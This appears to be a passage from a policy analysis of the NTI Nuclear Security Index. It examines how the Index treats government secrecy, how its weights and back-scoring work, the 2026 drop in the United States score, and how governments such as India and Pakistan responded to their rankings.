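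Penalising silence also removes an incentive to hide poor rules. If NTI gave every silent country an average score, a government with strict rules would gain by publishing them, but one with poor rules would score higher by keeping quiet. The governments with the most to hide would benefit most, and others would learn to do the same. Anyone who rates AI companies would face the same problem with companies that do not reply.

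Sastry and Nayan (2012), two analysts at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, rejected NTI's approach soon after the first edition. In *The Problems with the NTI Ranking on Nuclear Security*, they argued that the Index had mistaken a problem with collecting data for a problem with nuclear security. A country without available data may still have good security measures. They wrote that researchers should not rank a country if they do not know enough about its system, and that NTI should have put such countries in a separate category.

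They also disputed that these countries had been silent. Officials from India and other states that refused to answer NTI's questions had described their regulatory systems at international meetings. For example, one official gave a presentation on the security of Indian nuclear installations at a symposium in Vienna in 2009. A government that won't answer an American organisation's questions may still disclose information elsewhere, and a careful researcher would look for it.

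Sastry and Nayan are right that missing data do not show that a country's security is poor. If only governments with poor security kept quiet, silence would be strong evidence of poor security. But in 2023 eight of the nine nuclear-armed states, ranging from the United States to North Korea, did not reply. States with nuclear weapons have reasons for secrecy unrelated to how good their security is, so outsiders can infer little about their security from their silence.

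Leaving these countries out of the ranking, however, would omit some of the stocks that outsiders most want to know about. Israel and North Korea, for example, both have plutonium that a thief could use. Other governments might also ask to be left out. NTI could keep these countries in the ranking and still answer most of the objection by stating which scores came from published rules, which from proxies and which from the absence of information.

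### Security and assurance

The disagreement continues partly because a single score covers both security and assurance. Security is how likely a country is to stop a theft, and assurance is how much reason the country gives outsiders to believe that it would. Publishing good rules immediately increases assurance without making the material any safer.

A country can do well on security and badly on assurance, or the reverse. Israel may have excellent security but gives almost no assurance of it. By contrast, NTI names seven countries, including Egypt, Kazakhstan and South Africa, whose regulations do not require operators to screen staff before hiring them. Outsiders know more about vetting rules in those countries than in Israel, but what they know is worrying.

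NTI's argument about confidence justifies a low score for assurance, but not for security unless secrecy itself makes theft easier. Secrecy could have that effect, because outside criticism can expose bad practice and officials who expect no criticism may become careless. But that claim needs its own evidence, and a country's failure to publish its rules is not evidence for it.

The Index already has a measure close to assurance, a topic called international assurances within its global norms. In 2023 this topic covered published regulations, reports and declarations of stocks, and reviews by foreign experts. NTI found that scores on it had fallen since 2020 for 11 of the 22 countries with material. Only Belarus and the United Kingdom had improved, by hosting reviews. Such changes are useful to know about and can be measured without guessing what happened inside a nuclear site.

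Israel scored 8 out of 100 on this topic in 2020. Under the 2023 weights, that took almost 5 points off its overall score, on top of the 3 it lost for scoring zero on accounting. NTI could avoid counting secrecy twice by publishing the assurance score separately and basing the security score only on what it knows or can reasonably infer about security.

Mixing the two also affects NTI's written findings. For 2026, NTI states that India, Israel and North Korea do not have regulations requiring nuclear facilities to keep inventory records. An inventory record lists the material a site holds, so this would be an alarming gap in a country that separates plutonium. A reader would conclude that operators in all three countries are free not to keep one.

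For Israel, the evidence described in 2023 does not support that conclusion. Economist Impact had found no published Israeli regulations of any kind but thought it more than likely that Israel had rules on accounting. Unless Israel has since disclosed its rules to NTI, the accurate finding would be that it has no publicly known requirement, which is a fair criticism of its openness.

The evidence probably differs for the other two countries. India publishes at least some of its nuclear security regulations, so researchers may have read the relevant ones and found no such requirement. The 2023 researchers relied on experts to assess North Korea's accounting. One sentence in the findings therefore groups a gap that researchers may have found in a law with an expert judgement and a lack of information. A government that wanted to help all three countries would need to know which of these applied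 to each country.

Something similar may have happened in the assessment of radioactive sources. In 2023 the question of whether a country had security requirements for these sources could be answered only "Yes" or "No or no data available". If NTI kept the same answers in 2026, some of the 54 countries and areas it reports as having no requirements may have requirements that nobody entered in the database. A simple improvement would be to add the separate "no data" answer that the assessment already uses for other questions, such as how many illegal firearms a country has seized.

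### What a government can safely publish

A government deserves more blame for secrecy if it could have disclosed more without helping a thief. Sastry and Nayan note that India's government, which rejected the Index, has argued that transparency and nuclear security contradict each other. Whether they do depends on the kind of information, and NTI asks for general rules, national stock totals and reviews by foreign experts, not for guard rosters.

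General rules are the easiest to publish safely. A thief who reads that employees must pass a background check learns only what he would have expected. A requirement to plan for a design basis threat is equally harmless to publish, but a thief could use the number of attackers it assumes to decide how many people to bring. A government can also safely announce that it requires yearly exercises, as long as it keeps the results secret.

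Publishing rules carries some risk if the rules are bad. A criminal could read NTI's list of countries that do not require staff screening and try to get someone hired at a site in one of them. But job applicants would soon find out whether a site screens its staff, so secrecy would hide the missing rule only for a while. The regulator can add the rule, and is more likely to do so if other governments ask about it.

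Stocks of nuclear material are a harder case. A thief can't learn where the material is from a national total, unless the country has only one site. According to Sastry and Nayan, China, India, Israel and Pakistan keep their totals secret for a different reason, which is that rivals could use them to judge the size of their nuclear forces. They added that a country with a small arsenal might come under pressure at home to catch up with a larger rival if it published its total. This argument about deterrence is serious but has little to do with theft.

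It is also weaker for civil material than for weapons. NTI's 2023 questions gave up to 4 points for declaring civil stocks and up to 2 for declaring military ones. NTI found that only Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom have declared their civil stocks of highly enriched uranium every year in the past decade. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, so having them does not prevent a country from making regular declarations. But even Economist Impact accepted that there are sound security reasons not to publish specific details of quantities and sites, and a government can reasonably declare a total without saying how much is in each building.

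Reviews by foreign experts need the most care. A short summary can say when the experts came, which subjects they examined and whether the government accepted their recommendations. A full report may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. NTI could more safely reward a later statement on how many recommendations the country had carried out, instead of giving an extra point for a full report. The statement would show outsiders whether the review had led to changes without giving attackers a list of faults.

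By these standards, Israel could disclose that its operators must keep inventory records. This would not help a thief, and Israel could have shared it privately during data confirmation. This supports NTI's decision to put the burden of proof on Israel. But a government that does not acknowledge its nuclear programme cannot easily describe how it accounts for the plutonium, so even this harmless answer would cause diplomatic problems.

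## Calculating a score and reading a change in it

Once the researchers have settled every answer for a country, they combine the points into a weighted total out of 100. The arithmetic is simple, but how much weight to give each topic is a matter of judgement. Economist Impact published the formulas and weights for the 2023 edition. NTI still combined five weighted categories in 2026, though it may have changed the weights.

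### From points to a total

Researchers first score each indicator. They add up the points a country earned on that topic and divide by the points it could have earned:

indicator score = 100 × points earned ÷ points available

A country with 4 of the 5 points for on-site physical protection gets 80. The researchers then take a weighted average of the indicators in each category. If the indicator scores are I₁, I₂ and so on, and their weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, then:

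category score = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + …

The third step rescales each category between the lowest and the highest country. If a country's category score is x:

rescaled score = 100 × (x − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

The total is a weighted average of the five rescaled categories, C₁ to C₅:

total = W₁C₁ + W₂C₂ + W₃C₃ + W₄C₄ + W₅C₅

Economist Impact used Australia to show how a score is calculated. In the category for quantities and sites, Australia got 100 for the amount of material, because it has less than 5 kilograms, and 100 for sites and transport. It got 75 for the trend in its stock, which was unchanged and so earned 3 of 4 points. The first two indicators were each weighted 37.6 percent and the third 24.8 percent, so the category score was 37.6 + 37.6 + 18.6, or about 94. The other four categories work the same way, and the five together give the total.

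| Category | Australia's score in 2023 | Weight | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities and sites | 94 | 19% | 17.9 |
| Security and control measures | 89 | 27% | 24.0 |
| Global norms | 96 | 19% | 18.2 |
| Domestic commitments and capacity | 100 | 19% | 19.0 |
| Risk environment | 89 | 16% | 14.2 |
| Total | | 100% | 93 |

Rescaling made no difference to Australia's 94, because the lowest score in that category was 0 and the highest was 100. But if the lowest had been 40 and the highest 90, rescaling would have turned a country's 65 into a 50, and that country would lose points whenever the highest score rose. Its score would show where it stood between the lowest and highest of the 22 countries, not the share of points it had earned.

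The rescaling seems to have had little effect. Israel's 2020 scores on the seven security topics, combined using the 2023 weights, come to 43.9, and NTI published a score of 44. If rescaling had stretched the scores in the security category, the two numbers would probably differ.

### What the weights imply

A topic's share of the total score is its own weight multiplied by the weight of its category. The independent regulator topic had a single yes-or-no question and carried 41 percent of a category worth 19 percent of the total, so that question was worth 7.8 points out of 100. On-site physical protection carried 20 percent of a category worth 27 percent, so its four questions, on licensing, inspections, the design basis threat and testing, were together worth 5.4 points.

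The same calculation gives the value of any other answer, leaving the rescaling aside.

| Answer | Worth in 2023, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The country has an independent nuclear security regulator | 7.8 |
| It holds less than 5 kilograms of material, not 500 tonnes or more | 7.1 |
| Its stock is shrinking, not growing | 4.7 |
| It requires a design basis threat | 1.1 |
| It has joined an international pledge to act against insider threats | 0.7 |
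| It requires staff to report suspicious behaviour | 0.4 |
| It requires sites to keep an inventory record | 0.3 |

In the pledge, INFCIRC/908, governments promise to take national measures against insiders. Joining it raised a country's score more than requiring staff to report a suspicious colleague. This can happen without anyone deciding that the promise matters more, because the topic that includes the pledge has only 5 points and the topic of insider threats has 11, so each insider-threat point is worth less.

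There are good reasons to give the regulator a high weight. A regulator that takes instructions from the ministry promoting nuclear power might overlook violations of any rule, which makes every other answer on security less reliable. Governments can also use the weights to decide what to do first. Economist Impact considers expert judgement about the weights important if the Index is to guide policy.

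But if enforcement determines how much the rules are worth, the formula should multiply the two scores, whereas NTI adds them. A country with hardly any rules can therefore get the full 7.8 points for having an independent regulator, and political interference lowers a country's score by the same amount whether its rules are excellent or poor.

Independence also comes in degrees, so a single answer is a poor basis for so many points. NTI could divide the same weight among several questions that outsiders can answer, such as who can dismiss the regulator's leaders, who approves its rules and who controls its budget. A government that interfered in one of these ways would then lose only some of the points.

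Because the category scores are added together, a country can also make up for weakness in one category with strength in the others. In 2023 a country with no rules for guarding its material could in theory have scored 73, one point more than Kazakhstan has now. Such a country is unlikely to exist, but smaller trade-offs affect real scores. The Standard's *Pakistan’s Nuclear Security Index Score Rises by 3 Points* reports that Pakistan got 100 for domestic commitments and capacity in 2023. That category supplied 19 of its 49 points, about as many as its material and its security rules combined. A country's worst result may be a better guide to the danger of theft than its average.

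### Three other sets of weights

NTI and Economist Impact chose the default weights after long discussions with the expert panel. Their 2023 data model, a spreadsheet that anyone could download, offered three alternatives. Neutral weights treat the five categories as equally important, while equal weights treat the 21 indicators that way. The third set comes from principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the countries differ most.

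The method starts with a table of covariances, which measure how much each pair of scores varies together. It derives the weights from the table's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction along which the data are most spread out. Scores get less weight if they mostly repeat information found elsewhere or contribute little to the spread.

| Share of the total in 2023 | Expert | Neutral | Equal | Statistical |
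|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities and sites | 19 | 20 | 14 | 3 |
| Security and control measures | 27 | 20 | 33 | 40 |
| Global norms | 19 | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| Domestic commitments and capacity | 19 | 20 | 14 | 15 |
| Risk environment | 16 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Independent regulator alone | 7.8 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| On-site physical protection alone | 5.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 8.4 |

The neutral figures for the two single topics depend on each category's 20 percent being split evenly. The statistical figure for the regulator depends on Economist Impact having used an old name for that topic in its list of weights. The same reversal appears in the sabotage ranking, where the topic names are clear. The regulator gets 9.7 points and on-site protection 6.6 under that ranking's expert weights, compared with 3.2 and 8.1 under its statistical weights.

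The statistical weights measure how much countries differ, so they don't show that the experts overrated the regulator. A protection that every country had would get no weight, however important it was. The amount of nuclear material also gets a weight of zero, although a country with no material would have nothing to steal. Economist Impact warns users not to treat these weights as an alternative to the expert ones, because they don't reflect how much each topic matters in itself.

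The method also assumes that the differences between countries do not come from large measurement errors. That assumption is doubtful here because the calculation treats Israel's zero for accounting, which comes from secrecy, the same as a zero that researchers found by reading a country's law. Some of the 40 percent for security measures may therefore reflect differences in secrecy.

Neutral and equal weights are less objective than they look. Under equal weights, security measures make up a third of the total only because NTI divided them into seven topics. If it had merged cybersecurity with physical protection, the share would have fallen. *From Equal Weights to Empirical Weights* (Fulton, Tomic and Sharma, 2026) argues that equal weighting in an index of economic freedom is likewise a modelling assumption and not a neutral default. The AHS Index, a 2026 health security index on which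 Economist Enterprise also worked, still uses neutral weights for its analysis and lets users change them.

This choice of weights affects a country's total more when its category scores are uneven. If only the category weights change, Australia gets 94 with the neutral weights and 92 with the statistical ones. The difference is small because all five of its category scores lie between 89 and 100. The total could change more for a country such as Pakistan, which scored 100 in one category and 21 in another.

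The United States was an extreme case in the first edition. It came 13th of 32 countries, but Security Magazine reported that, according to the index's makers, it would have come second without so many nuclear sites. In 2023, the question on the number of sites was worth at most 2.7 points, so it alone could no longer have such a large effect.

A change of weights would affect some parts of the 2026 ranking more than others. The top three countries have 91 or 92 points, and the Netherlands and Norway tie for fourth with 83. But Belgium, in tenth, is only 6 points behind those two. That gap is smaller than the number of points the regulator question was worth in 2023, so the order of the seven countries from fourth to tenth doesn't mean much.

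### Making old scores comparable

In back-scoring, NTI recalculates the scores of earlier editions using the newest questions. The table compares the 2023 totals that Economist Impact and The Standard reported at the time with the 2023 totals implied by NTI's 2026 results.

| Country | 2023 score as first published | 2023 score implied in 2026 | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 93 | 92 | 92 |
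| Pakistan | 49 | 48 | 47 |
| India | 40 | 39 | 37 |
| Iran | 29 | 31 | 31 |
| North Korea | 18 | 20 | 25 |

Going by the published totals, Iran improved by two points and India lost three, but NTI counts no change for Iran and a loss of two points for India. Rounding alone could explain the one-point differences between the two versions of the 2023 scores for India and Pakistan, but not the two-point differences for Iran and North Korea.

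Old scores have to be recalculated when the questions change, as they did in 2023 for the topic of international assurances. Economist Impact added possible answers to three of the topic's seven questions, on annual reports, declarations of civil stocks and IPPAS missions, which raised the maximum from 13 points to 18. Israel scored 8 out of 100 on this topic in 2020, which equals one point of 13. The same point would have given it a 6 under the new questions, and a reader might have thought that Israel had become more secretive. Back-scoring prevents this mistake by applying the maximum of 18 to both years.

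For each new question, the researchers ask what they would have found at the time of the earlier edition. This is easy when an answer has a date. For example, a country that joined the pledge on insider threats in 2017 gets the point for 2018 and 2020. The 2020 edition had already counted this pledge in a broader question about international pledges, so Economist Impact removed it from that question to avoid counting it twice.

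Regulations are harder to date. If the researchers could not tell whether a cybersecurity requirement already existed in 2020, they asked the government. If they could not ask, they made an assumption based on whether the country had changed its rules on nuclear cybersecurity in recent years. This probably makes secretive countries look more stable than they are, because the researchers would miss unannounced changes.

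The researchers also correct old mistakes. If they discover a law they missed in 2020, they add the point to the 2020 score as well, so that the discovery does not look like progress. This is the right policy for measuring change, but it means NTI may later revise a score that a government has already quoted.

Even a properly back-scored change can be hard to interpret. Belgium and Germany each lost 5 points between 2023 and 2026, and NTI lists both among six countries whose combined stocks of highly enriched uranium grew. Under the 2023 weights, a country whose stock had been shrinking and then began to grow would lose 4.7 points, which would explain nearly all of either fall. The question ignores the size of a change, so a few extra kilograms for a research reactor would have been enough to cause that loss.

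### The American fall of 2026

Back-scoring gives the United States 76 for 2023, so its fall to 66 reflects changes in the answers and not just in the questions. NTI attributes the loss of independence at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to three executive orders from 2025, and finds that the orders also undermined the application of internationally accepted principles of security culture.

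In its findings, NTI does not divide the ten points among these changes and the suspension of international cooperation, but the 2023 weights allow a rough estimate. Changing the answer on the regulator from yes to no would have lowered a country's score by 7.8 points. Losing one point for security culture would have lowered it by 0.7, as would ending one voluntary action, such as contributing to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund, if the country had no more than the six needed for full marks. Three of these smaller losses would bring the total fall to almost 10 points. If the 2026 weights are similar, the answer on the regulator accounts for most of the decline.

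The United States dropped only from 11th to 14th in the ranking, because few countries had scores close to its own. Kazakhstan, Belarus and France overtook it. Over the same period, Belarus gained seven points and ratified the amended convention on protecting nuclear material.

President Trump issued four executive orders on the nuclear industry on 23 May 2025, according to Nuclear News. NTI's findings refer to three orders but do not name them. One of the four, Executive Order 14300, required the NRC to rewrite its rules. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) says the government's reforms aim to make the NRC's work faster, more efficient and more consistent. It warned in July that they should not weaken public confidence in the agency's independent oversight. The project therefore treats the NRC's independence as something that could still be protected, whereas researchers answering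 NTI's question had to decide whether it was already lost, if that question is still yes-or-no.

Most of the consequences for sites were also still to come when NTI published its scores in September. In a 2026 speech, an NRC official expected the first final rules under the order towards the end of that year, and more in 2027. The American score therefore fell because of who could influence the regulator. If the new rules turn out to be weaker, the score for security measures could fall in the next edition.

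The NRC also regulates only part of what the theft ranking covers. It licenses commercial power reactors, civilian research reactors and the few private plants that handle highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy and the armed forces hold most of the country's weapons-usable material and guard it under their own rules, so political pressure on the NRC does not directly change how they protect it.

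The size of the fall is a poor measure of how much protection has been lost. Under the 2023 weights, a country that abolished all its rules on physical protection and cybersecurity would have lost 9.7 points, almost exactly as many as the United States lost. Abolishing those rules would make theft easier almost immediately. The loss of an independent regulator has a slower effect, as inspectors hesitate to report a fault or a commission hesitates to order an expensive repair. It is a good reason to expect worse security at civilian sites in future, but weak evidence that any site is less secure today.

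Some evidence about oversight in practice comes from outside the Index. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that in 2026 the NRC approved changes to its security inspections, including those that test guards with mock attacks. The changes are part of a revised programme for power reactors that cuts resources for security inspections by about half. Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has sharply criticised the agency's approach. The title of Lyman (2026), *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, compares it with the day before the 2001 terrorist attacks.

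Fewer inspections could make a site easier to attack even under an independent regulator, though more efficient inspections could offset some of the cut. Neither effect would necessarily change a country's Index score. Under the 2023 questions, the United States could halve its inspection effort and keep all its points for on-site reviews and mock attacks, as long as its rules still required both.

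## How governments have reacted

Governments with high or rising scores like to quote them, while India, which ranks near the bottom, has dismissed the Index as unsound. Other nuclear-armed states have often said nothing, and most did not respond when NTI asked governments to check its data in 2023. Pakistan's score rose sharply in 2020, so it is a useful case for judging whether the rankings lead to reform, as NTI hoped.

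### India's rejection

NTI published its first edition on 11 January 2012 and ranked India 28th of 32 countries. Within a week India's foreign secretary, Ranjan Mathai, rejected the result. Businessworld reported that he blamed "faulty methodology", especially on issues relating to India, and "unreliable information". The timing was awkward because New Delhi was hosting the last preparatory meeting for the second Nuclear Security Summit that month, but according to Sastry and Nayan, the Index did not come up there.

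Jose K. Mani, a member of parliament, then asked what the government had done about NTI's concerns. NTI wanted India to be more open, make its regulator truly independent and improve its transport rules. V. Narayanasamy, a minister of state in the prime minister's office, answered in writing on 9 May. In the Government of India's *Security of Nuclear Materials* (2012), he repeated the charge that NTI's methodology was faulty and added that its report tended to "equate as a general principle security with transparency".

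The minister was right that the Index mixes the two, but he did not answer the criticism of the regulator, which is about more than transparency. To show that India took security seriously, he listed the treaties it had joined and the $1 million it had promised to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund. NTI looks at the same kind of evidence and had already given India good marks for its international commitments, so the government was defending the part of its record that NTI had criticised least.

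Some Indian critics agreed with NTI about the regulator. *Nuclear Security* (Ashok and Rajagopalan 2014), a paper for the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, pointed out that the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board got its budget from the Department of Atomic Energy, which also had administrative powers over it. The paper quoted a former chairman of the board as saying that 95 percent of the members of its evaluation committees were on the department's payroll.

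India's government introduced a bill for a new regulator in September 2011, after the Fukushima accident and four months before the first Index. Parliament dissolved without taking it up, and a second version had made no progress by January 2016, according to South Asian Voices (2016). If the first bill had passed, India's score would probably have risen, and NTI might have seemed to deserve credit for a reform that began before the Index existed.

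India still did not check its draft scores in 2023, so there is little sign that the government has come to accept the Index. But it has become somewhat more open. The foreign ministry published a report on nuclear security around the time of the 2014 summit. India also ratified the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. NTI raised India's score by two points in 2016 for ratifying the protocol and cooperating with the United States.

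Ashok and Rajagopalan suggest that India had a stronger reason to be open than its ranking in the Index. India wanted to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, and secrecy was hurting its image among the governments that would decide whether to admit it. Ashok and Rajagopalan disputed much of the Index but still thought India could use it to review its own practices.

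### The charge of Western bias

Sastry and Nayan made a broader accusation than the government did. They thought the Index divided the world into North and South, and cited a heading in the 2012 report, "Wealthy and Democratic States Score Higher". They also suspected that NTI had a hidden agenda to make states reveal the size of their stockpiles and to promote the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, an American programme to remove highly enriched uranium from civilian sites.

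NTI replied three days after Sastry and Nayan's first article appeared. It said it championed the American programme but did not include it in the scoring. It also said it had taken the one-kilogram threshold from an IAEA document, and had relied on an international panel of experts and the Economist Intelligence Unit's reputation for objective analysis. Sastry and Nayan answered that a respected name does not make a method correct. They were right about that, but the programme's absence from the scoring weakens the first half of their theory.

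The results give little support to the charge if it means that the researchers mark Western countries more generously for the same facts. In 2012 the United States came 13th and France 19th. In 2014 NTI gave China 100 out of 100 for having an independent regulator, although Ashok and Rajagopalan thought the regulator was not independent enough of the country's atomic energy authority. Pakistan overtook India in the same edition. The United States' fall in 2026 is the largest of any country so far.

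Some results that look like prejudice have a more ordinary explanation. Ashok and Rajagopalan found it irrational that in 2014 India, Japan and Pakistan tied for 22nd place on quantities and sites, behind the United States and Russia, which have far more material and many more sites. But that category also includes a question on whether stocks are growing. In 2016, NTI listed India, Japan and Pakistan among the countries with growing stocks, along with the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, which are American allies. The same question probably lowered the scores of India, Japan and Pakistan in 2014 and produced the odd ranking.

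The charge that the choice of questions favours Western countries is harder to dismiss. Rich democracies tend to publish their regulations and can afford the staff to write detailed ones, so an index that counts written rules suits them. Ashok and Rajagopalan also argued that the Index's designers shared a Western view of reprocessing as a danger. In the 1950s, India planned its nuclear programme around reprocessing, partly to use its large thorium reserves. It was then cut off from foreign nuclear supplies for almost 30 years, which made reusing its own fuel more attractive. These reasons for separating plutonium do not make it any harder to steal.

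Scoring countries on international cooperation raises a newer problem of this kind. The United States and Russia founded the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in 2006, and it grew to 89 members before it paused after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The United States and Romania then set up a replacement. NTI reports that 63 of the countries in the Index have joined it, and that Russia, China and India have not. NTI is probably right that these three have lost a useful way of working with others. But joining now depends partly on a country's relations with Washington, so points for membership would partly measure those relations.

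The charge has consequences even where it is wrong. South Asian Voices wrote that people in India generally saw the Index as an "anti-India Western non-proliferation document", and argued that rankings make governments defensive when they should be discussing weaknesses. A minister may find it harder to propose a reform he would otherwise support if he fears that he will appear to have given in to an American organisation.

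### Scores as a credential

Finland's government cited its Index scores in its progress report to the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit and added that its security arrangements needed continuous improvement. NTI concluded that the Index had helped Finland and Australia clarify their priorities. Finland's citation is weak evidence for that, since it shows only that Finnish officials thought the scores would impress other governments.

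Since 2023, only Finland and Switzerland have added a requirement for on-site guards and outside responders to exercise together every year. The two countries came first and third in the 2026 sabotage ranking, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE among global leaders in nuclear security progress* (2026). The countries at the bottom of the ranking did not adopt the reform, though they could have gained more from it.

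The United Arab Emirates' nuclear regulator quickly publicised the country's result, announcing on 23 September 2026 that it had tied with Australia for fourth place in protection against sabotage. Al Bayan's *الإمارات الرابعة عالمياً في حماية المنشآت النووية* (2026) reports that the country's score for security measures had risen from 66 to 86 since 2023. The regulator's head, Hamad Al Kaabi, took the result as confirmation that the country's regulatory framework was strong and effective.

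The UAE rose in the index because its regulator had tightened its requirements for physical protection and cybersecurity, as OGN also reports, and for vetting staff. These are real reforms, but Al Kaabi's word "effective" goes beyond what NTI measured, which was mostly whether the requirements existed. The UAE also had a particular reason to want outside praise, because its Barakah plant had been attacked. After the attack, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint statement The attack on the Barakah Nuclear Plant* had already reaffirmed that the plant met the highest international standards.

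Britain went further by co-hosting the 2026 launch, which would make it awkward for the government to dismiss a bad result later.

Low-ranked countries can also celebrate their results, because NTI names the most improved country as well as the best. When Pakistan was named most improved in 2020, its ambassador in Washington, Asad Majeed Khan, welcomed the news on Twitter. He added that Pakistan's improvement was the second largest by any country since 2012 (Daily Times, 2020), though NTI (2020) had said this only of its improvement in regulations. He did not mention in the tweet that Pakistan still ranked 19th of 22 countries.

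Unlike a plain ranking, the title gives governments at the bottom a reason to keep taking part. Sastry and Nayan feared that a ranking could make these governments complacent. They expected states known to be vulnerable to terrorists to point out that Japan or India ranked only a place or two higher, and to conclude that they needed no special precautions.

### Why Pakistan's score rose

Pakistan's overall score rose by seven points in 2020, and its score for security and control measures rose by 25. Under the 2023 weights, a 25-point gain in that category adds 6.75 points to the overall score, which is almost the whole improvement. Business Recorder's *Nuclear Security Index ranks Pakistan 'most improved country' in nuclear security* (2020) quotes NTI as saying that most of the gains came from new regulations.

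The most important of these was probably PAK/925, a regulation on the physical protection of nuclear material and installations that Pakistan issued in July 2019. It also covers insiders, computer systems, security culture, evaluations and incident reporting, so this one document could supply answers to many of NTI's questions.

According to NTI's country profile, Pakistan's score in the sabotage ranking rose by 20 points for on-site protection and by 25 each for accounting, cybersecurity and security culture. These rises are consistent with one more point out of five for on-site protection, two out of eight for cybersecurity, and one out of four for each of the other two topics. If so, only five more points on the answer sheet raised the score for the whole security category by 15.

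The Index may have encouraged Pakistan to issue the regulation. NTI had been telling Pakistan's government since 2012 which rules were missing, and in 2014 it predicted further improvement, as Dawn (2014) reported. But the Stimson Center's *Assessing Pakistan’s Nuclear Security Upgrades after ratification of the 2005 CPPNM Amendment* (2021) explains that the work began earlier and had other causes. The 2005 amendment extends the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) to domestic sites and transport.

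| Year | What Pakistan did | Change in its score for security measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Began a national plan, with IAEA help, to close gaps in nuclear security | No Index yet |
| 2014 | Told the Nuclear Security Summit that it was considering ratifying the amendment | +8 |
| 2016 | Ratified the amendment and adopted cybersecurity rules | +2 |
| 2018 | Strengthened its rules on insiders | +6 |
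| 2019 | Issued PAK/925, which had been pending for a long time | No edition that year |
| 2020 | Announced that it would host an IPPAS mission | +25 |

The treaty is a better explanation for the regulation's contents than the Index is. PAK/925 covers the amendment's 12 principles of physical protection as far as they concern operators. In *Development of Nuclear Security Regulations in Pakistan to Address International Obligations*, Abbas, Rizwan and colleagues, writing as staff of Pakistan's regulator, attribute the rules to treaties, good practice abroad, the current threat and operating experience. Officials would prefer to credit a treaty rather than an American organisation, so their account does not rule out some influence from NTI. But Pakistan had promised at a summit to consider ratifying the amendment, and then ratified it, so it would have needed a regulation like PAK/925 even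 without the Index.

The jump in the score also exaggerates how much changed at the sites. Before 2019 the regulator already applied the IAEA's recommendations and American regulations to Pakistan's plants. Officials who reviewed the amendment after the 2014 summit found that Pakistan met most of its technical requirements and mainly needed to put existing measures into formal rules. Pakistan therefore gained some of the 25 points for formalizing what it already did.

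Pakistan's regulator now bases inspections and licences on the regulation, so it does more than describe measures that already existed. An upgrade of physical protection at the oldest reactor in Karachi also began in the same year. In 2021, Pakistan still had no fixed timetable for reviewing its design basis threat, and its regulator was still writing the guide that would tell operators how to control access.

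Improvement in countries' scores had slowed by 2020, although NTI kept publishing the Index after the Nuclear Security Summits ended in 2016. This suggests that the Index had not driven reform worldwide. Fewer countries were improving in all three rankings, and those that did improve were gaining less on average. NTI linked the slowdown to the end of the summits. The Index's earlier effects are hard to separate from those of the summits. CASS's *NTI Index Pakistan with Most Improved Nuclear Security Credentials* (2020) notes that NTI published the first three editions shortly before summits.

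The summits thus seem to have had more influence, although governments had probably made the easiest reforms by then and relations between the major powers were getting worse. Pakistan's largest gain came four years after the last summit, but it followed from a promise its prime minister had made at one. The slowdown has continued. Of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, only 26 require staff to report suspicious behaviour, and only 12 require a cybersecurity assessment every year. No other country has started requiring joint exercises since 2023, and NTI finds that progress on strengthening regulators has stopped.

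### What other rankings have achieved

Political scientists have found clearer effects for some other rankings. In *Politics by Number*, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons (2015) studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which grades countries on how well they fight it. Using statistical models, they found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime if the report covered them, and also if it placed them on a watch list.

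*The Power of Ranking* (2019), by Kelley, Simmons and Rush Doshi, studied the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. It combined data on reforms and media coverage with an experiment on American portfolio managers and a case study of India. It found that governments responded to being ranked, and that some, including India's, reorganised their bureaucracies to improve their rank. The Indian government that took office in 2014 made the ranking a national goal, and the country climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years.

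India responded very differently to the two indices, most likely because they had different audiences. Foreign investors read the World Bank's ranking, and Indian politicians could present a higher rank as an economic success. The trafficking report has influence for another reason, which is that the United States can withhold some aid from countries in the lowest tier. Bank lending is a third source of influence. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Julia Morse, 2019) found that banks became more reluctant to lend to countries on an international blacklist, which pushed those countries to pass the required laws.

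NTI cannot put comparable pressure on governments. A low score does not raise a government's borrowing costs or reduce its aid, and few voters know about the Index. Its main audience is other governments and nuclear specialists, who matter to a country that wants to buy reactors or join an export group. The Index therefore probably influences governments less than these other rankings do, and mostly those that already care what that audience thinks.

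It would also be hard to repeat Kelley and Simmons's study for nuclear security. They could compare countries that the trafficking report covered with countries it did not yet cover, whereas NTI has ranked almost every country since 2012. The sabotage ranking partly solves this problem, because before 2016 NTI did not score the security rules of countries that had reactors but no weapons-usable material. A researcher could check whether those countries adopted rules faster once NTI began to score them, compared with countries whose rules it had scored from the start.

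### Rules adopted for the points

A government can improve its rank by passing regulations that it never enforces. In 2023, a full set of rules on physical protection and cybersecurity was worth almost 10 points, whether or not inspectors visited any sites. Governments can also see from their draft scores which points they are missing.

An outsider would need to know what guards and operators did before and after a new rule to prove that this happens, and governments keep that secret. Pakistan is not a good example because much of the practice came before the rule. China's perfect score for its regulator in 2014 comes closer to being one, if Ashok and Rajagopalan were right that the agency lacked independence, but there is no evidence that China arranged its regulator to please NTI.

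India's nuclear safety record shows how formal oversight can fall short. The nuclear regulator's safety review committee had made 3,200 recommendations to the Department of Atomic Energy and the state company that runs India's power reactors. Ashok and Rajagopalan, citing the country's auditor general, report that the two had not complied with 375 of them, or nearly 12 percent, by 2012. These recommendations concerned safety, where officials have less to hide than in security.

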